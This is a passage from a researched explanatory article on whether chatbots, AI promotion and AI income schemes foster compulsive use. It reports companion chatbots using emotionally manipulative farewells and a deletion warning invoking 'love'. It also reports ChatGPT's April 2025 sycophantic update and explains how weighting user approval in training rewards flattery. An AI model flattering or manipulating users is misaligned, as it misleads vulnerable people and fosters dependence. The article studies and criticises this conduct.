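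It is also unclear how far the companies planned these replies. De Freitas and colleagues argue that the apps' business models give the companies a motive, and that the absence of such replies from Flourish shows that an app with a different purpose behaves differently. But Flourish has a single supportive character, while Character.AI and some of the others offer many, often written by users. If a user writes a possessive boyfriend, the model may beg people to stay because that fits the character. The company could still instruct its models to let people leave, so it has some responsibility for these replies even if nobody planned them.

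Character.AI's account-deletion message is stronger evidence of deliberate design. According to Shen and colleagues, the message in 2025 read "You'll lose everything" and listed "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together" along with chats and characters. It is normal and useful to warn users that deletion is permanent, but the mention of love adds no information. Unlike a chatbot's reply, the message is the same for everyone, so somebody probably wrote or approved it. Dongwook Yoon, the senior researcher on the study, told UBC News that deliberate design decisions at some companies keep people online regardless of their health or safety. The UBC News article includes no response from Character.AI. No experiment has measured how many people the message stops from deleting their accounts.

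### How training on approval can produce flattery

A chatbot can also become more attractive without anyone deciding it should flatter people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened to ChatGPT.

OpenAI starts with a model trained on a large amount of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. This is reinforcement in much the same sense as in Skinner's laboratory, with a score in place of a food pellet. The score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

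The weight of each signal matters a great deal. Suppose a user asks about a plan to leave a steady job and sell candles. With invented numbers, a candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w, the total score is:

(1 − w) × quality + w × approval

When w is 0.1, the candid reply scores 0.77 and the flattering reply 0.63. When w is 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The scores are equal when w is one-third. Above that, the training favours the flattering reply, even though neither reply has changed and nobody has asked for flattery.

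In April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed memory and training data. It believes these changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. The new version of GPT-4o reached all users on 25 April. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded by changing the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

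OpenAI had not caught the problem in its tests before the launch. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive response from users, which it later called the wrong decision.

The Oxford trial suggests another reason why user approval can mislead developers. Companies usually collect ratings on short, separate conversations, and warmth is most appealing early on. The relationship-seeking models were 11 points more engaging on first use, but only 4 points more engaging after 20 sessions. A company that trains on first impressions will therefore overestimate how much warmth people want in the long run. Its model may also flatter users more than the company intended, because Kirk and colleagues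 found that increasing relationship-seeking also made their model much more sycophantic.

### Does flattery bring people back?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that flattery is common. They tested 11 models on requests for advice, confessions of bad behaviour and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Overall, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases, although the researchers had chosen only posts where the community ruled against the poster.

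In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version endorsed their behaviour and the other disapproved of it. People who got the endorsing version were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

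This could mean that flattery attracts people or that criticism puts them off. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled, and choose which one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those people were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

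So flattery attracts people when milder alternatives are available, at least in a first conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal decisions, many of them unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People who used the sycophantic version came to rate it almost as highly as their friends and family as a place to take a personal problem. The gap was about 0.4 points larger, on a seven-point scale, for people who used the neutral version.

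The two long trials found opposite changes in how understood participants felt. In the Oxford trial, the feeling declined over four weeks, even with warm models. In Ibrahim's, it grew, most of all with the sycophantic version, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. This may be because of the topics, since half of the Oxford participants discussed politics, or the models, since Ibrahim and colleagues used the more capable GPT-4o. The effect of active agreement may also fade more slowly than that of jokes and claims of friendship.

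This approval is predictable, and people seem to value it partly because it takes little effort to get. Ibrahim and colleagues found that after one conversation with the sycophantic version, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem. They were also more likely to feel they had talked about it enough. If that feeling keeps people from calling a friend, they could end up usually taking their problems to the chatbot.

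These experiments measured choices and intentions, not whether people came back. Companies have much better data on that, because they can give different versions of a chatbot to different users and count the visits.

### What companies earned, knew and intended

A feature can increase use without the company knowing that it will. A company can also know this and want more use without wanting anyone to lose control. Critics often treat evidence for one of four claims, that a feature increases use, that the company knew it would, that the company wanted more use, or that it wanted people to lose control, as evidence for all of them.

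Companies have a commercial reason to want more use. When De Freitas and colleagues tested the companion apps, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed advertisements, and every app except Flourish sold premium features. Companies earn more from advertising when people stay longer. They earn subscription income when people renew, but long conversations cost more to run, so a company that relies on subscriptions may care more about regular visits than long ones.

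The five commercial apps show no simple link between how an app makes money and how often it uses manipulative farewells. Of the three with advertisements, PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates, but Chai had the lowest. Replika and Character.AI, which had no advertisements at the time, were in between. Five apps are too few to settle whether advertising drives these farewells.

More is public about what OpenAI knew. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails in March 2025 from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises more of their New York Times investigation, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The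 team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about that spring's model, which the newspaper described as "too eager to keep the conversation going". The company overruled the team after tests showed that users kept coming back.

OpenAI's own account is similar but milder. OpenAI says its tests showed that people liked the update, though some testers had doubts about its tone and style. On either account, it had both the favorable results and its staff's doubts before the launch. It may not have known that users responded well because of the flattery, since it wasn't testing for that. A company that cared only about return visits would have had little reason to withdraw the update within days, as OpenAI did.

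The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says the Times found that OpenAI had optimised ChatGPT to increase interaction. It describes the damage to vulnerable users as unintentional. If so, OpenAI wanted people to use ChatGPT more and did not foresee all of the consequences. That is a serious criticism, but it does not mean the company set out to make people dependent.

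After the withdrawal, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to treat personality problems in a model as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good, and named emotional over-reliance as a safety concern.

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and warned staff that the new, safer version was not resonating with users, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025). A memo linked to the announcement set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. The episode suggests that safety and growth conflicted, at least in the short term.

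OpenAI also lets users choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". This gives people more control, but Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that choice alone will reduce sycophancy, because most people given a choice in their experiment picked the sycophantic version. Kirk and colleagues are more hopeful, because their participants came to like the more formal models better over time. Companies might get different ratings if they asked people after a month with each personality rather than after a few minutes.

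A company that sets a target for daily active users wants more people to open its product each day. It may not want them to lose control, and it could meet the target through new users alone. But the measure counts someone who enjoys a short chat the same as someone who tried to stay away and failed. A company that relies on it could therefore make compulsive use more common without intending to, and wouldn't find out unless it also asked people whether they had been trying to stop.

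## How can promoting AI, or trying to earn money with it, become compulsive?

A chatbot answers every message, but people who post about AI or sell things they made with it have to wait for other people to respond. Most posts get little attention and a few spread widely, and an app may sell a thousand copies or none. These rewards are rarer and less predictable than a chatbot's replies, so the comparison with gambling could fit promotion and selling better than it fits chatting.

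### Likes as rewards

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people post for likes much as rats press a bar for food. They analysed more than a million picture posts by 4,168 people. About half the people used Instagram, and the rest used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening.

The researchers looked at how long each person waited between posts. Posting again quickly takes effort, because the person has to find and upload another picture, but waiting means going without new likes. The more likes someone's posts usually get, the more they give up by waiting, so people who learn from likes should post sooner when likes are plentiful.

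Instagram users waited about 18% less time between posts, or roughly eight hours less, when their posts had been getting likes at a high rate than when the rate was low. On the forums, the wait was 8% to 18% shorter. For about 70% of the Instagram users, a model in which people learn from likes explained the timing better than one without learning. The other 30% posted at a pace that did not clearly depend on likes.

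These records can't prove that likes caused the faster posting, because someone on holiday, for example, may take better pictures and also have more of them to share. The researchers therefore had 176 people post memes for 25 minutes, as often as they wanted, on a site that resembled a social network. Each post got between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when likes were scarce. Likes affect how often people post, but the effect is modest, given that the average post got more than three times as many likes in the half with more likes.

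Both parts of the study compared high and low average numbers of likes rather than steady and erratic ones, so they support reward learning in general but not the slot-machine explanation specifically. A better test of that explanation would be whether, among people whose posts get the same average number of likes, those with more erratic likes post more. Lindström and colleagues also note that their data do not show whether intense social media use is addictive.

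Feedback affects what people post as well as how often. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used a program to detect moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. When a person's outraged tweets got twice their usual number of likes and shares, that person expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. Someone who would otherwise have sent 40 outraged tweets would send about 41. Brady and colleagues argue that this small effect could add up over time, and could be larger for people with many followers, whose feedback can rise by much more than double. They also found that the effect was weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer.

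They then compared each day's feedback with the previous week's average, as a rough measure of surprise. Better feedback than usual predicted more outrage the next day in both samples, while worse feedback predicted less outrage in only one. Brady and colleagues suggest that people notice likes more easily than the absence of likes. If so, people would learn more from good surprises than from bad ones. Zack and colleagues needed such an imbalance to explain why a gambler's losses don't cancel out the wins. But this study is only weak evidence for it, because the estimate for the other sample was too imprecise to rule out an equal effect of disappointment.

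People also copy those around them. In two experiments with 120 participants each, people scrolled through 12 tweets from a new network and then made 30 choices between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. Among those who saw a mostly outraged feed, the odds of choosing the outraged tweet first, before they received any likes, were about five to one. Likes then affected their choices less than those of people who had seen a neutral feed. Because the researchers rewarded participants for getting likes, the experiments show that people can learn what a network approves of, but not how much they want its approval.

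### Posting about AI

Lindström and Brady did not study people who promote AI, but there are reasons to think their findings would apply to them. Attention on social media is very uneven. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical post about AI gets 20 likes and one in 50 gets 10,000. That one post gets 91% of all the likes. Under the learning rule described earlier, with a learning rate of 0.1, it would raise the number of likes the person expects from 20 to about 1,000, and it would take 24 ordinary posts to bring that expectation back below 100. Since people post sooner when likes are plentiful, one such post could speed up someone's posting for weeks. But all 24 ordinary posts would be disappointing, and many people would lose interest before posting them all.

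Posting and checking are rewarded on different schedules. Each new post is another chance of a hit, as on a variable-ratio schedule. Refreshing the page doesn't bring more likes, so it is more like checking email. A person could therefore post once a week, and easily stop posting, but still lose hours of sleep to checking.

Each new model gives promoters something new to post about. When posts about one model stop getting attention, a promoter may have lost the audience or may only need to wait for the next release, so it is hard to tell when the rewards have ended. But attention rises fairly predictably around a launch, so it is sensible to post a lot that week, as technology reporters do.

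The design of social networks may also push people towards bigger claims. Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll (2023), in *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression*, note that popular platforms show how many people liked a post but not how many disliked it. In their simulations, people who learned from this one-sided feedback generally expressed more extreme opinions than those who saw both counts. Data from Twitter and several online experiments supported the main assumptions and tested the predictions.

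Suppose a post saying that AI will change some office jobs gets 100 likes and 10 dislikes. Another post, saying that AI will replace all office workers by next summer, gets 150 likes and 600 dislikes. If the author can see only the likes, the second post will seem more successful. The same would happen with an extreme prediction of disaster. This may help explain hype, but a person can exaggerate for likes without finding it hard to stop.

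AI influencers, people with large followings for their posts about AI, have other reasons to keep posting. Lindström and colleagues found that people with more Instagram followers seemed to get less value from each like, and that likes had less effect on them in the meme experiment. For someone with half a million followers, advertising deals or course sales may matter more. An influencer who posts ten times a day because a sponsor pays for it is doing a job, but the behaviour would look more compulsive if the influencer had no contract to fulfil and had decided to take a month off, then started posting again within days.

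### Many cheap tries

People also use AI to produce songs, books, apps, pictures and videos for sale. Some of this work earns royalties or bonuses that depend on how many people see or play it. AI makes each attempt cheap and quick, so a person can try far more often. Gambling machines are harmful partly because they also allow frequent bets.

Some of the best figures come from music, where the streaming service Deezer uses software to detect songs generated entirely by AI. According to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), it was receiving almost 75,000 of these songs a day in April. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that by October the number was nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. Yet AI songs made up only 1–3% of streams.

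The typical AI song therefore probably has few listeners, although the two shares are not directly comparable because streams also include decades of older music. Low quality may not be the reason, since 97% of people in a survey of 9,000 that Deezer commissioned couldn't tell two AI songs from one human-made song. Deezer also leaves AI songs out of its recommendations, which makes them harder to find.

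Wendel reports that up to 85% of the streams of AI songs in 2025 were fraudulent. If that were still the case, genuine listening to AI songs would account for less than half a percent of all streams. Deezer excludes fraudulent streams from royalty payments and concludes that people upload AI songs mainly to commit fraud. Deezer licenses its detection software to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

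A person who uploads thousands of songs and has bots play them isn't waiting for a lucky hit. But the 85% is a share of streams, not of people, so a few fraudsters could produce most of the streams while many more hobbyists upload songs that hardly anyone plays. The hobbyists, checking each morning whether a song has become popular, would be the ones who resemble gamblers.

Building apps to sell is less like playing a slot machine. A developer with a coding agent may finish an app in a weekend, but it can take weeks to find out whether anyone will pay for it. Someone who launches a new app every weekend will get results more often, just as a developer who runs several agents does, but still far less often than someone playing a slot machine.

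### A losing bet with plenty of winners

An activity can lose money on average and still produce many success stories. Suppose each attempt to sell something made with AI costs $10 and has a 1% chance of earning $500. The average attempt brings in 0.01 × $500 = $5, which is $5 less than it costs.

| Tries | Total cost | Chance of at least one win | Chance of being ahead | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
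| 20 | $200 | 18% | 18% | −$100 |
| 100 | $1,000 | 63% | 8% | −$500 |
| 300 | $3,000 | 95% | 3% | −$1,500 |

After 100 tries, a person has a 63% chance of having won at least once (1 − 0.99^100), but needs three wins to come out ahead. Someone with one win has earned $500 and spent $1,000. If the $500 arrives in one exciting payment and the $1,000 is spent in small charges, they could easily think of this as a success. Losses disguised as wins on gambling machines have a similar effect, although here it can arise without anyone designing it.

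Now suppose that 10,000 people try 20 times each. About 1,800 of them win at least once and have something to post about. On average, the winners are about $350 ahead. The other 8,200 have each lost $200 and have less reason to tell anyone. Across the whole group, the average loss is $100, but someone who sees only the winners' posts would expect to make about $350.

Those posts can keep the activity going. If each winner's story persuades six people to try, the next round will have about 10,900 people, with no better odds than before. This can happen even if every winner tells the truth, as long as winners post more often than the people who lost.

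Losing streaks are also hard to interpret. At these odds, 37% of people will miss on all of their first 100 tries. If a shop quietly stopped showing AI-made books to customers, the chance of a sale would fall to zero. But an author would need about 300 misses in a row, costing $3,000, before a streak that long had less than a 5% chance of happening at the old odds.

A better AI model can make a losing idea profitable, whereas a slot machine's chance of winning stays the same on every play. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of earning $500. If a new model cut the cost of a try from $10 to $1, an average loss of $5 would become an average profit of $4. But everyone else could use the model too, and as competing sellers added more products, each seller's chance would probably fall. Below 0.2%, the tries would lose money again. It may therefore be reasonable to retry a failed idea when a new model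 comes out, but the same reasoning can justify retrying it forever.

### Schemes that promise automated income

Some companies sell the hope of large earnings. In March 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sued Click Profit, a company that offered to set up and run online shops for customers. It charged a "management fee" of at least $45,000, plus thousands more for stock, and told people to expect six- to eight-figure incomes. One of its founders appeared in advertisements fanning himself with wads of cash.

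Click Profit also said it had spent $5 million on a supercomputer that used AI to find profitable products. The FTC said in its complaint that this technology did not exist, according to Entrepreneur's *‘Passive Income’ Amazon AI ‘Scheme’ Allegedly Scammed Customers*. Amazon suspended or blocked about 95% of the shops. More than 20% of the Amazon shops earned nothing after fees, and about a third had less than $2,500 in lifetime sales, compared with an investment of at least $55,000.

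The FTC has brought similar cases against other sellers. The losses below are allegations, and several of the cases ended in settlements.

| Source | What the company promised | What buyers paid or lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, on Click Profit | "Passive income" from online shops that used advanced AI | At least $45,000 each; most lost everything they paid | Permanent ban from selling business opportunities; judgments of $13.6 million and $7.3 million, partly suspended |
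| FTC, on Air AI | Substantial earnings, with refund guarantees | Up to $250,000 each | Ban from selling business opportunities; $18 million judgment, largely suspended, with $50,000 to pay |
| FTC, on Publishing.com | Substantial income from e-books and audiobooks | Amount not stated; thousands of people harmed | $1.5 million payment; evidence required for future earnings claims |
| FTC, on FBA Machine | Guaranteed income from online shops with AI-powered software | More than $15 million in total | Handover of money from several accounts and from property sales |
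| FTC, on Automators AI | "Passive investment income" from online shops supposedly powered by AI | Millions of dollars in total | Surrender of millions in assets; lifetime ban for the businesses and two owners |
| FTC, on Ecommerce Empire Builders | An "AI-powered Ecommerce Empire" that could make millions | Almost $2,000 for training, or tens of thousands for a ready-made shop | Temporary court order halting the business |

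These cases show serious financial harm, but they are poor evidence of compulsion. A person who pays Click Profit $45,000 makes one decision based on false information, then waits while somebody else runs the shop. The buyer has no action to repeat, and few of these buyers got a win that could reinforce one. Unlike slot machines, which need the player's constant attention, these schemes promise passive income.

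Publishing.com's business comes closer to the gambling pattern. It sold a course, renamed AI Publishing Academy in April 2023, and offered buyers an add-on programme that included software. According to the FTC's complaint, the company said the software could write outlines, manuscripts and drafts of whole books. Customers could quickly publish one book after another, each a new chance to earn money. MyChesCo's *FTC Finalizes $1.5 Million Order Over Self-Publishing Claims* reports that, as the FTC alleged, most customers did not earn the advertised income. Some may have stopped after one disappointing book, while others may have gone on to publish thirty.

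The people who publicly reported success may not have been typical customers, or customers at all. The FTC says Publishing.com gave people incentives to post positive reviews, and MyChesCo reports an allegation that employees and other interested parties wrote some of them. In the invented example, honest winners already made the odds look better than they were, and reviews like these would exaggerate the odds further.

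People may also promote an AI product because they have paid to resell it. According to the FTC's complaint against Air AI, some customers came to buy a conversational AI for their own business, and the company sold them expensive licences to resell it, with the prospect of earning back up to $100,000 or more and a chance to get in on the "ground floor". These buyers then had a strong financial reason to promote the product, whether or not it worked. Air AI's customers were often left in debt, according to the FTC (2025). Someone in that position who keeps promoting the product could look obsessive when they are mostly trying to recover their money.

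### What day trading suggests

Financial trading is a useful comparison because researchers have asked traders directly about loss of control. Day traders buy and sell within the same day, hoping to profit from small changes in price. By one estimate, only about 5% of them make money in the long run. In both day trading and selling AI products, skill plays some part, winners are easy to find online, and a bad month may just be bad luck.

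Cox, Kamolsareeratana and Kouwenberg (2020), in *Compulsive gambling in the financial markets*, surveyed Dutch people who invest their own money. They took the nine American criteria for gambling disorder, such as repeated failure to control, cut back or stop gambling, and replaced "gambling" with "trading financial products". They classed the 4.4% of investors who reported at least four symptoms as compulsive gamblers, and the 3.6% who reported three as problem gamblers.

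Investors with compulsive symptoms traded more often and took bigger risks. They were also more likely than similar investors to be in financial trouble, though a survey can't show whether the trading led to the trouble or the trouble led to the trading. The researchers acknowledge that a questionnaire can only indicate a possible problem, and that a psychiatrist must observe a person more than once to make a diagnosis.

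In the same research, 44.7% of investors said they invested partly for the fun or the challenge, ten times as many as had compulsive symptoms, and 13.4% wanted a small chance of getting rich. Both groups traded less actively than those with compulsive symptoms, and their finances were about the same as other investors'. If selling AI products resembles investing, most people who do it for excitement or in the hope of a big win will not have a serious problem.

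The 4.4% can't be applied to AI sellers, and it doesn't hold for traders everywhere. Cox and colleagues cite a Korean study that found 21.5% of investors met its criteria for compulsive gambling, and a Thai study that found compulsive or problem symptoms in 14.4%. The samples differed, so it's unclear how much the rates really differ between countries.

Trading and gambling problems often occur in the same people. The review *Stock and cryptocurrency trading and problem gambling behavior* describes a study in which 90.8% of day traders also took part in traditional gambling, a significantly higher share than in the general adult population. They also had more gambling problems than people who did not day trade. *The Gamblification of Investing* reports that a small proportion of investors in several countries have sought help from gambling clinics because of their investing. Investing was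 also one of the ten main themes researchers found in posts on an online support forum for gamblers.

This overlap has at least two possible explanations. Fast trading may give people gambling problems, or people who already like to gamble may take up trading. *The Gamblification of Investing* links both activities to overconfidence, impulsiveness and a taste for excitement, which fits the second explanation. If it is right, schemes to make money with AI may mostly attract people who would otherwise bet on football or buy cryptocurrency. The schemes could still harm these people, but removing the schemes might not reduce compulsive behaviour much overall.

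Loscalzo, Rogier and Velotti (2025), in *Problematic trading*, warn against assuming that excessive trading is a form of gambling. They reviewed 23 theoretical papers, 12 of them from psychology and health. Ten of those 12 used a behavioural addiction framework, usually by comparing trading with gambling, and only four treated problematic trading as distinct. Loscalzo and colleagues recommend interviewing traders in depth before deciding what the problem is and how to measure it. Otherwise, researchers who simply replace "gambling" with "trading" in a questionnaire will find gambling symptoms because they measure no others.

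The same caution applies to AI. Asking people whether they are preoccupied with selling AI products would flag anyone who had just started a business. It might also miss problems specific to this work, such as friendships damaged by constant promotion.

Several of the papers in the review suggest that fear of missing out, the worry that others are gaining while you are not, causes excessive trading. This would fit a field where new models keep appearing and sellers urge people to get in early. It is probably a better explanation of why people start than of why they can't stop. Overconfidence, which appears in even more of the papers, could explain both, since people who overestimate their skill will blame a loss on bad luck. But theorists proposed these causes, and the review did not test them.

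Some of the papers instead attribute the problem to the structure of the market. Brokers who earn a fee on every trade make money whether or not the client does, so they have a reason to encourage more trading. Similarly, a company that sells credits for generating songs or videos earns as much from a song that nobody plays as from a popular one.

AI and gambling overlap most directly in bots that trade or bet automatically. Using one could help some people, because they no longer place each bet themselves, but it could also let them lose money while they sleep. Much would depend on what they did while the bot was running. Someone who checks its balance every ten minutes and changes its settings after each loss still has most of a day trader's habits. A clinical paper also titled *Problematic trading* notes that constantly checking prices can damage sleep and work, even among casual investors.

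### Compulsion, fraud, need and reasonable risk

Suppose four people each upload 50 AI songs in a week. The first has written a program to play them and collect the royalties. The second has lost her job, has tried everything else she can think of, and needs money for rent. The third has set aside $500 to find out whether the songs will sell, and will stop when the money runs out. The fourth promised his wife in spring that he would stop, and is hiding the credit card bills from her.

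Only the fourth person's behaviour looks compulsive, but neither Deezer's data nor the amount of money each person lost would distinguish him from the others. The man who can't stop may have spent less than the woman who needs rent money, and he might have lost far less than someone who trusted Click Profit.

Continuing after a run of losses can be reasonable, because it takes a long time to learn the odds. In the invented example, a 2% chance of success would be enough to break even, and a 3% chance would bring an average profit of $5 a try. About 37% of people would win exactly once in 100 tries if the true chance were 1%, and about 15% would if it were 3%. One win in 100 is therefore only weak evidence of a losing activity, and an optimistic person could reasonably continue for a while. Whether someone keeps to a limit set in advance is a better sign of compulsion than the losses themselves.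 Someone who stops at the limit has taken a risk, but someone who raises it each time, and wishes they hadn't, may have a problem.

Fraud can also leave people in debt, and trying to earn the money back may become compulsive. Gamblers often respond to a loss by betting more to recover it, which is known as chasing. People who have put $45,000 on credit cards for a worthless online shop have a strong motive to do the same, and another scheme that promises a large, quick return may seem like the only way to repay the debt.

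It is unclear how often this happens. Lindström, Brady and their colleagues measured posting, Cox and colleagues measured symptoms among investors, and the FTC documented money lost. None of them asked people who promote or sell AI whether they had tried to stop and failed, so the argument that these activities can become compulsive relies on analogy. The analogy is fairly close for someone who runs a trading bot and watches it all day, weaker for someone who posts about every new model, and weakest for someone who pays once for promised income and never receives it.

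## Does heavy chatbot use make people feel worse?

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran to see how different versions of ChatGPT affect people's wellbeing. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, 981 of whom finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral, professional voice, or a more engaging voice. They also randomly assigned what people talked about. Some got a personal topic each day, such as their most treasured memory, some got a practical one, such as budgeting, and the rest could talk about anything. There were nine conditions in total, with about 109 people in each.

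The trial measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. According to the main paper's revised abstract, the conditions had no significant effect on these measures, but people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, emphasised differences between the conditions, and some copies online still do. For example, it reported that people who talked to ChatGPT by voice were less lonely than people who typed for the same length of time. But the condition people were in could affect how long they used ChatGPT. Among the tenth of participants who used it most, the most common condition was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic. Someone who talks to a dull voice for 20 minutes a day may have an unusually strong reason to, such as loneliness, while someone who talks that long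 to an engaging voice may just be enjoying it. Comparing people with equal use can therefore undo the balance that random assignment created.

### People chose how much to use it

All participants had the same five-minute minimum and chose for themselves whether to use the chatbot longer, so the link between longer use and worse outcomes didn't come from random assignment.

Suppose 1,000 people take part in a study, and 200 of them have a bad month because of a breakup or a lost job. 100 of them start using the chatbot heavily, as do 50 of the other 800. Two-thirds of the 150 heavy users are therefore having a bad month, compared with about 12% of the light users. If a bad month adds half a point to a person's loneliness score, the heavy users will end up about a quarter of a point lonelier on average than the light users, even though the chatbot in this example has no effect on anyone. Adjusting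 for how lonely people were at the start would not remove this difference, because the bad month came later.

OpenAI describes the links with usage as correlations, not causal effects. Cathy Mengying Fang, who led the trial at MIT, told reporters that the team was wary of people concluding that more use necessarily has negative consequences (Gulf News' *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*).

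The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely and with slightly less contact with other people, but either change might have happened without the chatbot. The researchers first measured emotional dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so they would have missed any change in the first few days.

Even the heavy users in this trial also used ChatGPT fairly little. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged about 28. The man with five virtual lovers chatted for roughly four times as long each day as that user.

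### Emotional use is concentrated in a small group

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT use, where nobody had asked people to chat. To avoid having people read the conversations, they used programs to search more than three million of them for signs of loneliness, affection, dependence and similar feelings. They focused on voice conversations and compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day.

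Emotional conversations were rare even among the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. Most of these people showed any given sign of emotional use in less than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations. Most of the signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text, so emotional use is probably even rarer among people who only type.

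A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few users. Suppose a chatbot makes 2% of its users lonelier by one standard deviation and has no effect on the rest. The average would change by only 0.02 standard deviations, and a trial with 1,000 people would almost certainly fail to detect that change.

The researchers also surveyed users and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The survey may have missed some of the most enthusiastic voice users because it appeared as a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

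Among power users with at least 14 days of voice conversations, most signs of emotional use stayed level or became less common over time, though a minority showed more of them. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in those people's lives caused the increase.

### Comparing chatbots with something else

A better way to find out whether chatbots affect loneliness is to give some people a chatbot and others a different activity. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* did this with Replika, in the trial where more people kept up the word games than the chatbot. Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, led another such trial with Sam, a chatbot her team designed to be an ideal supportive friend (UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026)). *AI for Proactive Mental Health*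 (2026) tested Flourish, the wellness app that let users leave without emotional manipulation.

| Source | People and length | Alternative to the chatbot | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study* | 155 adults, three weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| UBC | 296 first-year students, two weeks | A one-sentence daily journal, or texting another student | No better than the journal; only texting a student reduced loneliness |
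| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | University students, one semester | A control group | Fell slightly faster with the app |

None of these trials found that a chatbot made people lonelier, but the Replika trial could have missed a small effect. With groups of 78 and 77 people, a trial will usually detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The researchers also compared the 31 chatbot users who seemed most vulnerable, because of loneliness, low self-esteem or mental health problems, with the other 47. The vulnerable users did not report a larger effect on their relationships, but the groups were too small for this to be very reassuring.

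In the Flourish trial, loneliness fell over the semester in both the app group and the control group, as one would expect when students are settling in. Without the control group, the researchers might have credited the app with the whole improvement. The app's contribution was tiny, about 0.03 on a standardised scale, but the researchers counted everyone who received the app, including people who hardly used it. Counting everyone avoids the problem in the MIT and OpenAI trial, because people's choices about how much to use the app can't distort the comparison.

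Other studies report more benefit. Julian De Freitas found that AI companions can reduce loneliness about as much as interacting with a person does, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo found that talking to Replika can relieve loneliness in college students (PsyPost). De Freitas's experiments were short, so they don't conflict with Li's finding about how lonely students felt after two weeks.

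In the trials that lasted weeks, a daily chat made little or no difference to loneliness. Kirk and colleagues also found no discernible benefit after a month with warmer or colder chatbots. But participants were asked to chat for only about ten minutes a day, and most hadn't sought out a companion, so the trials can't show what happens to someone who stays up late talking to one every night.

### Following people for a year

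Researchers can't easily assign people to a year of heavy use, so the longer studies follow people who choose for themselves how much to use chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries four times over 12 months. They asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as conversation and companionship, so it covers much more than romantic relationships with chatbots. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use in each survey.

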